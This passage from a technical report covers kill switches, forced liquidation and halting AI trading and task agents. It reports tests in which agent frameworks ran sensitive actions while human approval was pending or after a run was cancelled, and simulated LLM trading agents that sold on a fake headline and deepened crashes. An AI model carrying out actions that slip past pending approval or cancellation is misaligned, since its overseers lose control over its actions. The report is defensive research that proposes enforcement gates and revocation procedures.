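A person may also miss the difference, since the order without protection looks like a routine sale that brings in money. Wang and Saxena recommend that each approval request reach the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control, apply only to that exact order, and show the broker's calculation of the maximum loss.

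The broker can also refuse the dangerous trade. Alpaca rejects option sales that have neither protection nor enough shares or cash to cover them, whatever the agent's code allows. This matters because 136 of the 215 open-source projects that Wang and Saxena found name Alpaca. The open-source tools schwab-mcp and tasty-agent don't check for cover, so the possible loss depends on what the broker permits in the customer's account.

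The audit relied on public code and documents, so it may have missed safeguards that brokers keep private and counted some that users have switched off. One person and an AI model did the scoring. The researchers also picked nine of the 26 systems for variety rather than popularity, so 17 of 26 is a poor estimate of how common the problem is. Of the other 17 systems, 13 could trade with no mandatory human step.

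## Blocking orders, cancelling them or closing positions

A kill switch that a faulty trading program can't disable may still leave the firm's position open, so the firm has to decide in advance whether a halt should also close it. Closing the position limits the loss if the price keeps moving against the firm, but locks in the loss if the price would have recovered. If positions in many accounts close at once while prices are falling, the sales can also push prices down further.

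### What the switches at CME and Nasdaq do

CME Group runs some of the largest American futures exchanges, where firms trade contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, an authorized risk manager can use the company's switch to block a firm's new orders and cancel those still waiting to be filled. The block takes less than a second, but the cancellations can take longer.

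The switch doesn't cancel resting orders while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens, so a firm that finds a fault 20 seconds before the open can't use the switch to keep its existing orders out of the opening trades. It also leaves in place mass quotes, which are messages that market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) use to update many prices at once.

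After the halt, the firm can send only the messages that keep its connection alive, so it can't use that connection to sell what it owns. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* explains that the switch can stop a single connection, a whole trading firm, or every firm whose trades a particular clearing firm guarantees. If the risk manager stops only the faulty program's connection, the firm can still close the position through another one. The firm loses that option if the clearing firm stops everything, at least on the exchanges where that clearing firm guarantees its trades.

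Nasdaq's switch for shares has an automatic trigger. As Nasdaq described it in 2020, a firm sets a limit on the total value of its trades in a day, or of its trades and open orders together. The exchange sends e-mails when the total passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95 percent of the limit. When the total exceeds the limit, the exchange disables the firm's order connections and cancels its open orders. A firm can also trigger the switch manually by lowering the limit below the current total.

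This switch has gaps too. Nasdaq calls it a "post trade, best efforts process", so a fast program can exceed the limit before the exchange stops it. The switch does not count or cancel orders that Nasdaq has passed on to other exchanges, and it leaves some late auction orders in place. Nasdaq's three American stock markets also keep separate totals, so a firm with a $10 million limit on each could trade almost $30 million before any of them stopped it.

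The limit measures trading activity rather than risk. It adds purchases and sales together, so a firm that buys $5 million of shares and then sells them has used $10 million of its limit but no longer holds the shares. A firm close to its limit could trip the switch by selling shares to reduce its exposure.

Neither exchange lists closing positions as a function of its kill switch. Either switch could have cut off Knight's orders on that exchange, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought there.

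### One account in three markets

The account from the first section holds 10,000 shares bought at $100 each, with a resting order to buy 2,000 more at $96 and a stop-loss order to sell 10,000 at $95. The halt starts when the price is $97 and the account has lost $30,000. The table gives the total loss for four responses, assuming both orders fill at their set prices.

| Response at $97 | Price falls to $94 | Price falls to $94, then recovers to $100 | Price goes straight back to $100 |
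|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $54,000 | $42,000 | $0 |
| Block new orders and cancel both resting ones | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Block new orders and cancel only the resting purchase | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Cancel both orders and sell everything at an average of $96.50 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |

If the price falls to $94 and stays there, cancelling every order is worse than doing nothing, because it also removes the stop-loss. If the price fell to $80, the account would lose $200,000 after the cancellation, compared with $82,000 without a halt. CME Group lists no exception for stop-losses, so a firm that uses CME's kill switch may need another way to limit losses on its open positions.

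Blocking new orders without cancelling anything gives the same results as no halt if both orders already rest at the exchange. But a stop-loss may exist only in the trading program, which sends a sell order once the price reaches $95. The block would stop that order while the resting purchase still went through, and the account would lose $64,000 at $94, more than with any response in the table.

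Selling at $97 looks best in the first column and worst in the last. If the price is equally likely to fall to $94 or return straight to $100, holding the shares with no orders loses $30,000 on average, while selling them loses $35,000. The $5,000 difference is the cost of a hurried sale. Selling would lose less on average only if the chance of the fall were above 58 percent, and a trigger based on past losses is little evidence that it is. The main benefit of selling is certainty, which is valuable to an owner who can't afford to lose $60,000.

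A halt can also increase risk by closing only half of a hedged pair. Suppose a firm owns 10,000 shares of one bank and has sold short 10,000 shares of a similar bank, both at $100. If both fall to $97, the firm loses $30,000 on the shares it owns and gains $30,000 on the short position. A loss limit that covers only the first bank would trigger a sale of those shares at $97 and leave the short position open. If both prices then rose to $106, the firm would lose $90,000 in total, although the complete pair would have lost nothing. A loss limit for hedged positions should therefore apply to their combined value, and a halt that closes one side should close the other too.

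### What happens when many agents sell

The example assumes that one account's sale doesn't make other accounts sell. Wang and Saxena simulated a market without that assumption, using the decisions of real AI models.

The first experiment gave gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash a position of 300 shares in each of 108 market situations, three times each. When the situation included an unsourced headline about a government investigation of the company, Luna sold in 77 percent of cases and the other two sold every time, usually the whole position. The models differed more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold, but it also bought after falls.

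The simulation covers one hour of trading, second by second, in a single stock with a true value of $100. Each agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes, and buys or sells as often as its model did in a similar situation. Net selling lowers the price, and lowers it more when the price has been volatile. Whenever the stock is below $100, other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of discount.

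Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- **A fake headline** about an investigation, which alone lowers the price by 0.1 percent.
- **A sell program** of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which alone lowers it by 2.6 percent.
- **An outside crash**, caused by the sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. It alone lowers the price by 9.2 percent, about as much as the American "flash crash" of 2010.

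Wang and Saxena tested three controls. A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its movements in calm periods. The freeze follows a fixed rule and doesn't wait for a model to respond. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position, but they don't sell what it holds. A source check stops agents from acting on a headline that has no second source.

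The results below are for 400 DeepSeek agents. Each figure is the deepest fall below $100, averaged over 50 runs.

| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
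| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Without controls, the DeepSeek agents nearly doubled the outside crash, and their investors ended up 6.9 percent behind people who had simply held the stock. The freeze and hard limits together removed the agents' effect on both price shocks and most of their effect after the headline. The exchanges' pause, Limit Up-Limit Down, reduced the outside crash only to 12.9 percent. The result depends heavily on the model, since Gemini agents deepened the outside crash only to 10.8 percent and Luna agents didn't change it.

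Wang and Saxena then replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss at the same 3 percent threshold, so that an agent sold its shares instead of keeping them. In 400 of 450 runs across the three shocks and three models, the price collapsed by more than half. Each round of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. The freeze didn't prevent this, because the stop-loss sales bypassed it. Even with the freeze on, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs.

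The speed of the sales explains much of the damage. The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. The sell program sold the same number over ten minutes, and the price fell 2.6 percent. But each share sold lowers the price by at least $0.0004 in this market, so selling all 120,000 at once would lower it by at least $48 before anyone stepped in to buy.

The agents' own trades can also set off the freeze on days without a shock. With 400 DeepSeek agents, it started 0.6 times per calm hour on average. With 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, it started 2.4 times, which would block new orders for about 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5. At that setting, the freeze and hard limits still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. A firm would probably still find 1.5 false halts an hour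 too many, but they would hardly affect an agent that trades once a day.

The simulation's design favors holding over selling. The stock is always worth $100, so the price always tends to recover and anyone who sells below $100 makes a mistake. Wang and Saxena partly addressed this by testing true news that lowered the stock's value by 8 percent. Agents without controls pushed the price well below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. But the value fell only once in that test, and holding would look worse if it kept falling.

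The agents also act more alike than real traders do. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline led to a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent) in only 13 percent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 percent with 600. Stop-losses spread over many prices would probably trigger each other less easily than hundreds at the same threshold. The figure of 400 in 450 is therefore better evidence of how a cascade works than of how often one would happen. The simulation also leaves out borrowed money, the main reason brokers close positions.

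### Why lenders close positions

An owner who has paid for shares in full can wait for the price to recover and risks only their own money. If the owner borrowed to buy them, the lender bears part of the risk. Suppose the owner of the 10,000 shares had put up $50,000 and borrowed the other $950,000. If the system only cancelled orders and the price fell to $94, the shares would be worth $10,000 less than the loan. Selling them at $96.50 would repay the loan and leave the owner $15,000.

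*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) examines a similar case in cryptocurrency. Perpetual futures are contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire, and some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their deposit. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a position of $10,000. A 10 percent fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange closes the position after a 9 percent fall. This step, called liquidation, leaves $100 to cover the costs of the sale. But if the price drops 12 percent before the exchange finds a buyer, the position has lost $1,200 and somebody else has to cover the missing $200.

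The exchange's insurance fund pays first. If it runs out, the exchange can close the positions of traders on the winning side and use part of their profits to cover the remaining loss. This last resort is called auto-deleveraging. A traditional clearing house also spreads such losses among its members, but people manage the process and can settle disputes in court. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that crypto exchanges often can't recover a debt later, so they need a rule that restores their solvency at once. An advisory halt, which leaves it to the trader to add money or sell, would be too slow for them in a crash.

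### The liquidations of October 2025

On October 10, 2025, an announcement of new American tariffs on Chinese goods led to the largest test of these rules so far. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, and Bitcoin fell to 18 percent below its record high, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). AMINA Group's *Market Update* (2025) reports that Bitcoin had recovered from $102,000 to $115,000 by October 15. Someone who owned Bitcoin outright could have waited out the fall, but a trader whose position the exchange closed at $102,000 missed a recovery of nearly 13 percent.

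It is harder to tell how much of the fall the liquidations caused. Binance, one of the largest exchanges, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven such episodes, therefore inferred intraday liquidations from trading flows and the total size of open contracts. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) measured liquidations directly from a log of individual trades, but only for the October episode, because the log begins in May 2025.

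That second study calls the process "subcritical", meaning that each liquidation set off fewer than one more on average. Such a chain dies out, unlike the collapses in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but it can still do a lot of damage. If every ten liquidations led to eight more, for example, the total would be five times the initial number.

Some exchanges could not stay solvent by closing losing positions alone. Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange that publishes its trades, closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes through auto-deleveraging, according to Chitra. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies three waves within five of those minutes, worth about $177 million, $93 million and $387 million. The first wave was mostly in lesser-known coins, and the last was mostly in Bitcoin, Ether and other large coins.

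Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $51.7 million more of the winners' profits than it needed to cover the shortfall. This excess corresponds to about $654 million of positions, nearly a third of the total it closed. The estimate depends on which alternative rule one considers ideal. Chitra proves that no rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at the same time. Even so, the estimate suggests that a binding halt can protect an exchange and still close far more positions than necessary.

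Auto-deleveraging can also break up hedges, because it closes winning positions. Finextra's *System stress market makers and the largest crypto liquidation ever regulatory lessons* describes this risk for market makers, who offset what they buy in one market with a position in another. In the example of the two banks, the exchange would close the profitable short position at $97. If both prices then fell to $90, the firm would lose $70,000 overall instead of breaking even. A market maker left without its hedge has good reason to stop offering to buy, which makes the next forced sale harder.

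A stop-loss offers limited protection in such a market. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, an analysis of the crash by the law firm Seward & Kissel, warns that there may be no one to sell to once market makers have left. It adds that some liquidations relied on a price from a single source, and that an index of several exchanges' prices might have changed the outcome. Some accounts may therefore have lost their positions to a partly false halt.

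### The broker that couldn't read a negative price

Excessive forced selling does harm, but a broker's failure to sell can be just as expensive. On April 20, 2020, the price of a benchmark American oil future fell below zero for the first time, because traders who held the contract near its expiry were willing to pay others to take it. It settled at −$37.63 a barrel. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settlement order from the CFTC, the American futures regulator, describes what happened at Interactive Brokers, a large broker that neither admitted nor denied the findings.

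The broker normally sells a customer's positions automatically when the account no longer holds enough money to support them. But its price system rejected negative oil prices as errors, so its credit system overstated the value of accounts holding the affected futures and never tried to close those positions. The halt was binding and its final element worked, but it failed because its trigger never received the true price.

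Customers couldn't reliably protect themselves either, because the same assumption about prices that had disabled the automatic exit had also disabled the manual one. Their screens didn't properly show negative prices, and the system wouldn't let them enter sell orders once the price was below zero.

A separate fault let customers take on more risk as the price fell. The broker normally required a deposit of $8,462.50 for one of the contracts, but its software capped the deposit at the contract's current value. At $2.50 a barrel, a customer could buy a 1,000-barrel contract with only $2,500. A customer who held it until it settled at −$37.63 a barrel would lose $40,130.

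Rejecting negative prices is a sensible check for most products. At Citigroup, for example, a price of −1 meant that data was missing. But CME had warned firms about negative oil prices more than two weeks before they occurred, and Interactive Brokers was still testing its changes when they did. The broker later compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million of losses, partly by forgiving debts they owed it, and paid a $1.75 million penalty. It therefore bore much of the loss that its automatic sales were supposed to prevent.

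A system that receives an impossible price should therefore alert someone and stop customers from adding to their positions, while still letting them sell. It should not just discard the price and carry on with the last normal one. As with a frozen price feed, the automatic sale can wait until a second source confirms the price.

### A rule for choosing

A halt can refuse new orders that would enlarge a position and cancel resting orders that would do the same. These steps do the least harm if the halt is a mistake, because the firm only misses trades. Orders that reduce the position, including an existing stop-loss, should still go through unless the fault may have corrupted them too. In that case, the firm should cancel them and place a new stop-loss through a separate system. The new stop-loss must not be able to sell more than the account still holds, since that would open a short position.

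Wang, Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an AI agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a single position loses more than a set share of its cost, ordinary code outside the model closes it. If the whole account falls too far from its peak, the code only stops the agent from opening new positions. In their main test, the agent held every position until the event was decided, so the results can't show whether closing early would have helped.

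Whether to close the position automatically depends mainly on how much of the owner's money is left. Call this the cushion, measured as a share of the position's current value. The halt should sell when

cushion ≤ largest plausible fall before a person can take over + cost of a rushed sale.

If the price could fall another 6 percent before someone can respond, and a rushed sale costs 0.5 percent, the halt should sell when the cushion shrinks to 6.5 percent. For an owner who put up $100,000 of the $1 million that the 10,000 shares cost, the cushion reaches that level at a share price of about $96.26, or about $74.87 if the owner put up $300,000. An owner who borrowed nothing never reaches the threshold, so the halt should hold the shares and call a person, unless the owner has set a lower limit on what they can afford to lose.

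A position that a fault created, like Knight's, also has to be closed, but not necessarily within seconds. If the cushion is large enough, a person can sell it gradually and get a better price. Selling in pieces also reduces the danger of a cascade, but doesn't remove it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 200 agents that sold all at once after the fake headline crashed the market in about nine runs out of ten. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never crashed the market, but 400 still did every time.

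Both numbers on the right-hand side of the rule grow in a crisis, because prices move faster and buyers disappear. A firm that sets them using data from calm markets will start selling too late, so it should use figures from days like October 10, 2025. If the halt then sells after every ordinary dip, the account carries too much debt for any kill switch to protect it cheaply, and the firm would do better to hold a smaller position.

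## Actions already under way when the halt arrives

A halt can only affect actions that have not yet taken effect. Every action has a commit point, after which the program that started it can no longer withdraw it by itself. An e-mail reaches that point when the program hands it over for delivery, a card payment when the payment company takes the money, and an order to buy shares when the exchange matches it with a seller. Before the match, the owner can ask the exchange to cancel the order, but the request may arrive too late.

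Stopping a program does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. If a trading program sends an order and crashes a millisecond later, the order can still execute because it is on the exchange's computer. An in-flight action is one that began before the halt and can still take effect after it. These actions are easy to overlook because the program that would normally report them may be the one that stopped.

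### The race between a cancellation and a trade

Many trading firms, brokers and exchanges send each other orders in a standard message format called FIX. In FIX, the status "Pending Cancel" confirms only that a request to cancel an order has arrived. *Order State Changes*, the FIX Trading Community's guide to order statuses, warns in capital letters that this status does not mean the order has been cancelled, though someone who has just pressed a kill switch could read it that way.

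The guide works through an order for 10,000 shares whose owner tries to cancel it partway:

| Event | Shares traded | Shares still open | Status the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the order trades | 2,000 | 8,000 | Partially filled |
| The owner sends a cancellation, which crosses with news of another trade | 5,000 | 5,000 | Partially filled |
| The broker acknowledges the cancellation | 5,000 | 5,000 | Pending cancel |
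| The rest of the order trades | 10,000 | 0 | Pending cancel |
| The broker rejects the cancellation as too late | 10,000 | 0 | Filled |

When the owner sent the cancellation, 8,000 shares seemed to be open, and all 8,000 traded anyway. In a milder version, 4,000 traded and the broker cancelled the other 4,000.

In the fourth row, nothing is left to cancel, but the status still reads "Pending Cancel" because FIX ranks that status above "Filled". A kill switch that reads only the status would miss the trade, so it also needs to read the share quantities.

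A rejected cancellation can also mean that the order has not arrived yet. Cboe's *Cancel Reject Message Fields* lists "too late to cancel" and "unknown order" as separate reasons for a rejection. If a kill switch uses its own connection to the exchange, its cancellation could overtake an order that the trading program has just sent. The exchange would reject the cancellation because it has no record of the order, and accept the order a moment later. A halt should therefore block new orders first, cancel the resting ones, and then check for any orders that arrived in between.

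A cancellation often has very little time to take effect before the order trades. When a share's price moves, fast traders race to trade against orders still at the old price before the owners can cancel them. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the failed attempts that ordinary market data leaves out. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the records covered 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers found about one race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100 index, and the most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A kill switch that needs a thousandth of a second to deliver a cancellation would take at least 100 times as long as these most common races.

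When a firm halts, most of its resting orders are not at risk of trading before the cancellation arrives. But those that do trade first are likely to be the ones the firm least wants, because an order to buy at $96 trades when the price is falling to $96.

A firm should assume that an order may still trade until the exchange confirms its cancellation. The account in the earlier example holds 10,000 shares and has a resting order to buy 2,000 more at $96 and a stop-loss order to sell 10,000 at $95. After the halt sends its cancellations, the account could still end up with 12,000 shares.

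The stop-loss is more dangerous if the halt also sells the position. Suppose the halt sends a cancellation for the stop-loss and immediately sells all 10,000 shares. If the price drops to $95 before the cancellation arrives, both sales go through and the account is short 10,000 shares. The halt could wait for confirmation of the cancellation before selling, but the position would stay open in the meantime. Changing the stop-loss into an immediate sale is better, where the exchange allows it. FIX has a replace request for such changes, and the exchange rejects it as too late if the original order has already traded in full. The account therefore sells its 10,000 shares only once, even if the stop-loss triggers before the replace request arrives.

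### Agent frameworks that keep acting after a stop

An exchange notifies the owner when a cancellation fails, but the software that runs AI agents may report that a run has stopped while one of its actions is still in progress.

Developers often build agents with a framework, which is a library of ready-made harness code. It usually includes controls that pause an agent for approval, cancel a run or end it after a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether these controls hold back actions in six open-source frameworks. The main tests used small fixed programs with no AI model, so the results didn't depend on a model's behavior. In each program, an action wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan defined what would count as a violation beforehand, so each test of a framework had a yes-or-no result.

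The tests looked for four failures:

- An action runs while another waits for approval. For example, an agent plans to delete a customer's account and e-mail a confirmation in the same step. The framework pauses the deletion but sends the e-mail. If the reviewer rejects the deletion, the customer has already read that the account is gone.
- An action runs twice when the agent resumes. An agent charges a customer's card and then asks for approval to ship the goods. When the approval arrives, the framework restarts the step from the beginning and charges the card again.
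- An action lands after a cancellation. A user cancels a run while a tool is preparing a bank transfer. The screen shows that the run has ended, but the tool keeps working in the background and sends the transfer a second later.
- An action lands after a timeout. A program waits 30 seconds for a hotel booking and then reports that it has given up. The booking goes through five seconds later, perhaps after the user has booked another room.

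| Framework | Parallel action ran during approval | Action ran twice on resuming | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for background tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for background tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for background tools | Yes |
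| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for background tools | No |
| CrewAI | No approval control to test | Not tested | Yes, for background tools | The action landed, and only then did the timeout appear |

All five frameworks that can request approval before an action failed the approval test. They represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. These designs schedule work in quite different ways, so a bug in a single product can't explain the result.

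The other columns show that some of the failures are avoidable. Three frameworks keep a record of completed work, so they don't repeat it when they resume. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for the developer but less misleading than a limit that doesn't work.

Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool is written. In LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks, it worked for tools designed to be interrupted but failed when the same tools ran on a background thread. The person pressing the cancel button cannot see which kind is running.

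Khan describes these results as a mismatch between what the controls' names suggest and what the controls do. The frameworks' makers never formally promised the stricter behavior, and LangGraph's documentation warns that a step restarts when execution resumes. The tests covered specific 2026 versions, so later releases may behave differently.

Small test programs can be contrived, so Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval and between one and three actions. LangGraph groups work into steps and runs the branches of a step in parallel. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause. The 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did not run, nor did the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. LangGraph developers can therefore make every action that needs approval wait for it by placing those actions after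 the approval on the same branch, rather than on a parallel one.

A faster reviewer couldn't stop the parallel action, because it finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could relay the reviewer's decision. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for keeping long-running jobs going through crashes. Temporal records each finished action and did not repeat any, even when Khan shut down the program doing the work and replayed the job's whole history. But a parallel action still ran while the job waited for approval, and actions still took effect after a timeout. A tool that regularly checked in with Temporal received the cancellation and stopped before acting, while one that never checked in carried on. These results don't contradict Temporal's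 documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and does not imply that waiting for approval pauses parallel work.

### How often models trigger the approval failure

The approval failure occurs only if a model requests a sensitive action and another action in the same turn. To measure how often models do this, Khan gave four models three office tasks each and ran their plans in LangGraph, with 100 runs per task.

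| Model | Runs in which the sensitive action executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The three tasks were chosen from a set of ten because they were the most likely to produce plans that combine the actions, so the total of 18 percent does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. Across all ten tasks, GPT-4o combined the actions in 14 percent of runs and Claude in 4 percent. The test workflow also placed the sensitive action on a branch beside the approval, the arrangement that had failed 577 times out of 577. Every combined plan therefore led to an unapproved action, so the table measures how often models make such plans.

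On tasks that Khan had not written, models rarely requested a write (an action that changes something, such as a refund) together with other tool calls. These tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. GPT-4o or Claude used tools in 431 turns, and 71 of those included a write. None of the 71 combined a write with a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more writes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a write, and Claude never did. The models usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time, so the gap in the frameworks rarely had any effect.

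That protection depends only on how the models tend to behave, and it can disappear when the task changes. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each involved two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team. It requested both changes in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these jobs for that reason, but jobs that need more than one change are not unusual. The benchmark's solutions need at least two writes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

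Khan found 13 public bug reports that describe repeated work, cancelled runs that continued, or trouble with parallel approvals. None of them describes an action that executed while its owner was still deciding. This failure may be rare, or people may not notice it. There is strong evidence that frameworks allow it, but nobody has measured how often it happens in real deployments.

### A gate in front of every action

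The proposed repair is SoundGate, a separate program that acts as an enforcement point outside the framework. A tool must submit each action to the gate and may carry it out only after the gate releases it. The gate checks five rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action, it refuses the copy.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
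4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

In the card example, the restarted step submits the same charge again, and the gate refuses it under the second rule. The gate refuses the late bank transfer under the first rule. The same rule blocks the late booking, provided the program that gave up waiting also cancelled the run at the gate.

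The account deletion is less straightforward because the gate holds only actions that a developer has marked as needing approval. Everything else on the parallel branches continues by design, since freezing harmless lookups would slow the agent for no benefit. But the confirmation e-mail would still go out unless the developer had marked e-mails too.

The gate can recognize a repeated action only if the action keeps the same name when the step restarts. If the program generates a new name for every attempt, the gate can't recognize a repeated charge. A name such as "refund for order 1234" fails when a customer is due two partial refunds on that order, because the gate would refuse the second as a repeat. The safest names identify the particular refund or payment, not just the order.

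Khan repeated the failed tests with the gate in place. The gate blocked every violation in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs executed an unapproved action. As with Munirathinam's interceptor, this result mostly follows from the design, but the design still had to be implemented correctly. An early version could release the same held action twice, one of the failures the gate was supposed to prevent. Random testing exposed the bug, and Khan fixed it.

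The gate adds little delay by the standards of AI agents. A request and its answer took a median of 53 millionths of a second when the gate kept its records in memory. When it saved each decision to disk first, so that it could still recognize copies after a crash, the median was roughly 7 to 11 thousandths of a second. In 20 customer-service episodes, Khan approved every write immediately. The gate released all 20 writes and added about a thousandth of a second to each, in episodes that typically lasted more than half a minute. Five episodes succeeded only without the gate and three only with it. Khan attributes the difference to ordinary variation between runs. This is plausible because the gate refused nothing, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

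The check takes 53 millionths of a second, at least five times as long as the most common race on the London exchange, so a high-speed trading firm that competes in those races would lose many of them. A slower trading firm could use such a gate. While saving every decision to disk, the gate handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 connections, but only 124 a second from a single connection. The higher figure is eight times Knight's rate of trading on the morning of its failure.

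The gate can't stop an action that bypasses it. Connecting a tool to the gate takes about 20 lines of code, but a developer has to find every tool that can change something. Khan therefore used the operating system to cut off the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A missed tool then produces an error the first time it tries to act, which is easier to notice than an unauthorized payment. In a real system, a separate program would have to send out the actions the gate releases, because the agent's own process could no longer reach the outside network. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions, and Khan tested all of these restrictions only on Linux.

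If the gate is down, nothing goes out, which is usually right for payments but could block an urgent cancellation. Held actions can wait indefinitely if nobody approves or rejects them. Khan's remedy is a small program that automatically rejects an action once its time limit passes. In a test, the rejection stood even when an approval arrived late.

The gate also can't recall an action it has released. If it releases a payment and the cancellation arrives a millisecond later, the payment still goes ahead. Someone who cancels a run therefore needs a list of the actions the gate has released that have not finished. Some actions also have more than one commit point. A card payment may first reserve the money and later take it, and the gate treats these as two actions. If a reviewer approves the reservation but rejects the charge, the customer's money stays reserved until another request frees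 it.

### Withdrawing authority from delegated work

A gate controls actions that leave one agent's tools, but the agent may already have passed work to other agents or companies that have their own credentials and queues. Suppose a company's purchasing agent asks a billing agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,200. The billing agent sends a request to a payment company and then shuts down. If the owner now stops the purchasing agent, the request can still be waiting in the payment company's queue even after the billing agent's service has acknowledged the cancellation, the purchasing agent's credential has stopped working, and both processes have ended.

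Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a procedure for this situation. They trace every credential, queued message and scheduled job back to the grant of authority that it ultimately relies on, which they call the root. Withdrawing that authority takes four steps:

1. Cut the authority at the root. A central record retires the current version of the grant, so nobody can use it to issue new credentials or delegate more work. The record also fixes the list of systems involved and of the messages already sent between them under the old version.
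2. Install a barrier at each provider, such as the payment company. From that point in its own log, the provider refuses to commit any action that relies on the retired version.
3. Account for what the providers accepted earlier. Each one gives a receipt for every relevant action that it committed before its barrier. Every message on the fixed list must also have a known end: some system accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.
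4. Issue a certificate that nothing more can commit under the old authority. If anything is missing, there is no certificate.

Cutting the billing agent's authority does not by itself stop the payment, because the payment company may not know about the cut yet. Suppose the agent sends its request at 9:59:59, the owner cuts its authority at 10:00:00, and the payment company installs its barrier at 10:00:02. What happens to the $1,200 depends on when the payment reaches its commit point.

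| Progress of the request | Does the supplier get paid? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The payment company commits it at 10:00:01 | Yes | Certified, once a receipt places the payment before the barrier |
| It comes up for payment at 10:00:03 | No, because the barrier refuses it | Certified, once the refusal is on record |
| It is still in the queue | Not yet | Not certified, because known work remains |
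| The payment company can't or won't say | Unknown | Indeterminate |

In the first case, the supplier gets paid even though the owner has already withdrawn the authority. The certificate means only that no further payment can follow, and recovering the $1,200 would take a separate request. The remaining risk therefore lies in the two seconds between the cut and the barrier, which an owner can shorten only by getting the barriers installed sooner.

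The procedure works only if the payment company checks the authority just before paying, even if it already checked when the request entered its queue. The request in the second case might have entered the queue at 10:00:01, before the barrier, and without a later check the company would still make the payment. The company judges "before" and "after" by the order of entries in its own log, since clocks on different computers may disagree. The clock times here are only for illustration.

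The list of messages can reveal a request in transit, which separate checks of the sender and receiver would miss. The billing agent's service could correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the payment company that nothing has arrived, while a request is still travelling between them. Nasdaq's kill switch has a similar gap for orders passed on to other exchanges.

Delegated work may also have more than one source of authority. If another department's grant alone is enough to justify the $1,200 payment, the payment can continue, but only after the system explicitly moves it to that grant and checks that the grant is still valid. If the payment needed both departments' approval, it has to stop. Cancelling everything downstream of the purchasing agent would be simpler, but could stop work that others had properly authorized.

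Zhu and Wang prove that their certificate is reliable if the list of systems is complete, every message has a unique identity, and every provider enforces its barrier and keeps truthful records. Their experiments test the logic in software they wrote themselves, with no real providers or payments. In each of the main cases, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it.

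| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation and received an acknowledgment | 2 of 2 |
| Also cut the authority at the root | 1 of 1 |
| Also installed a barrier where the action would commit | 0 of 2 |

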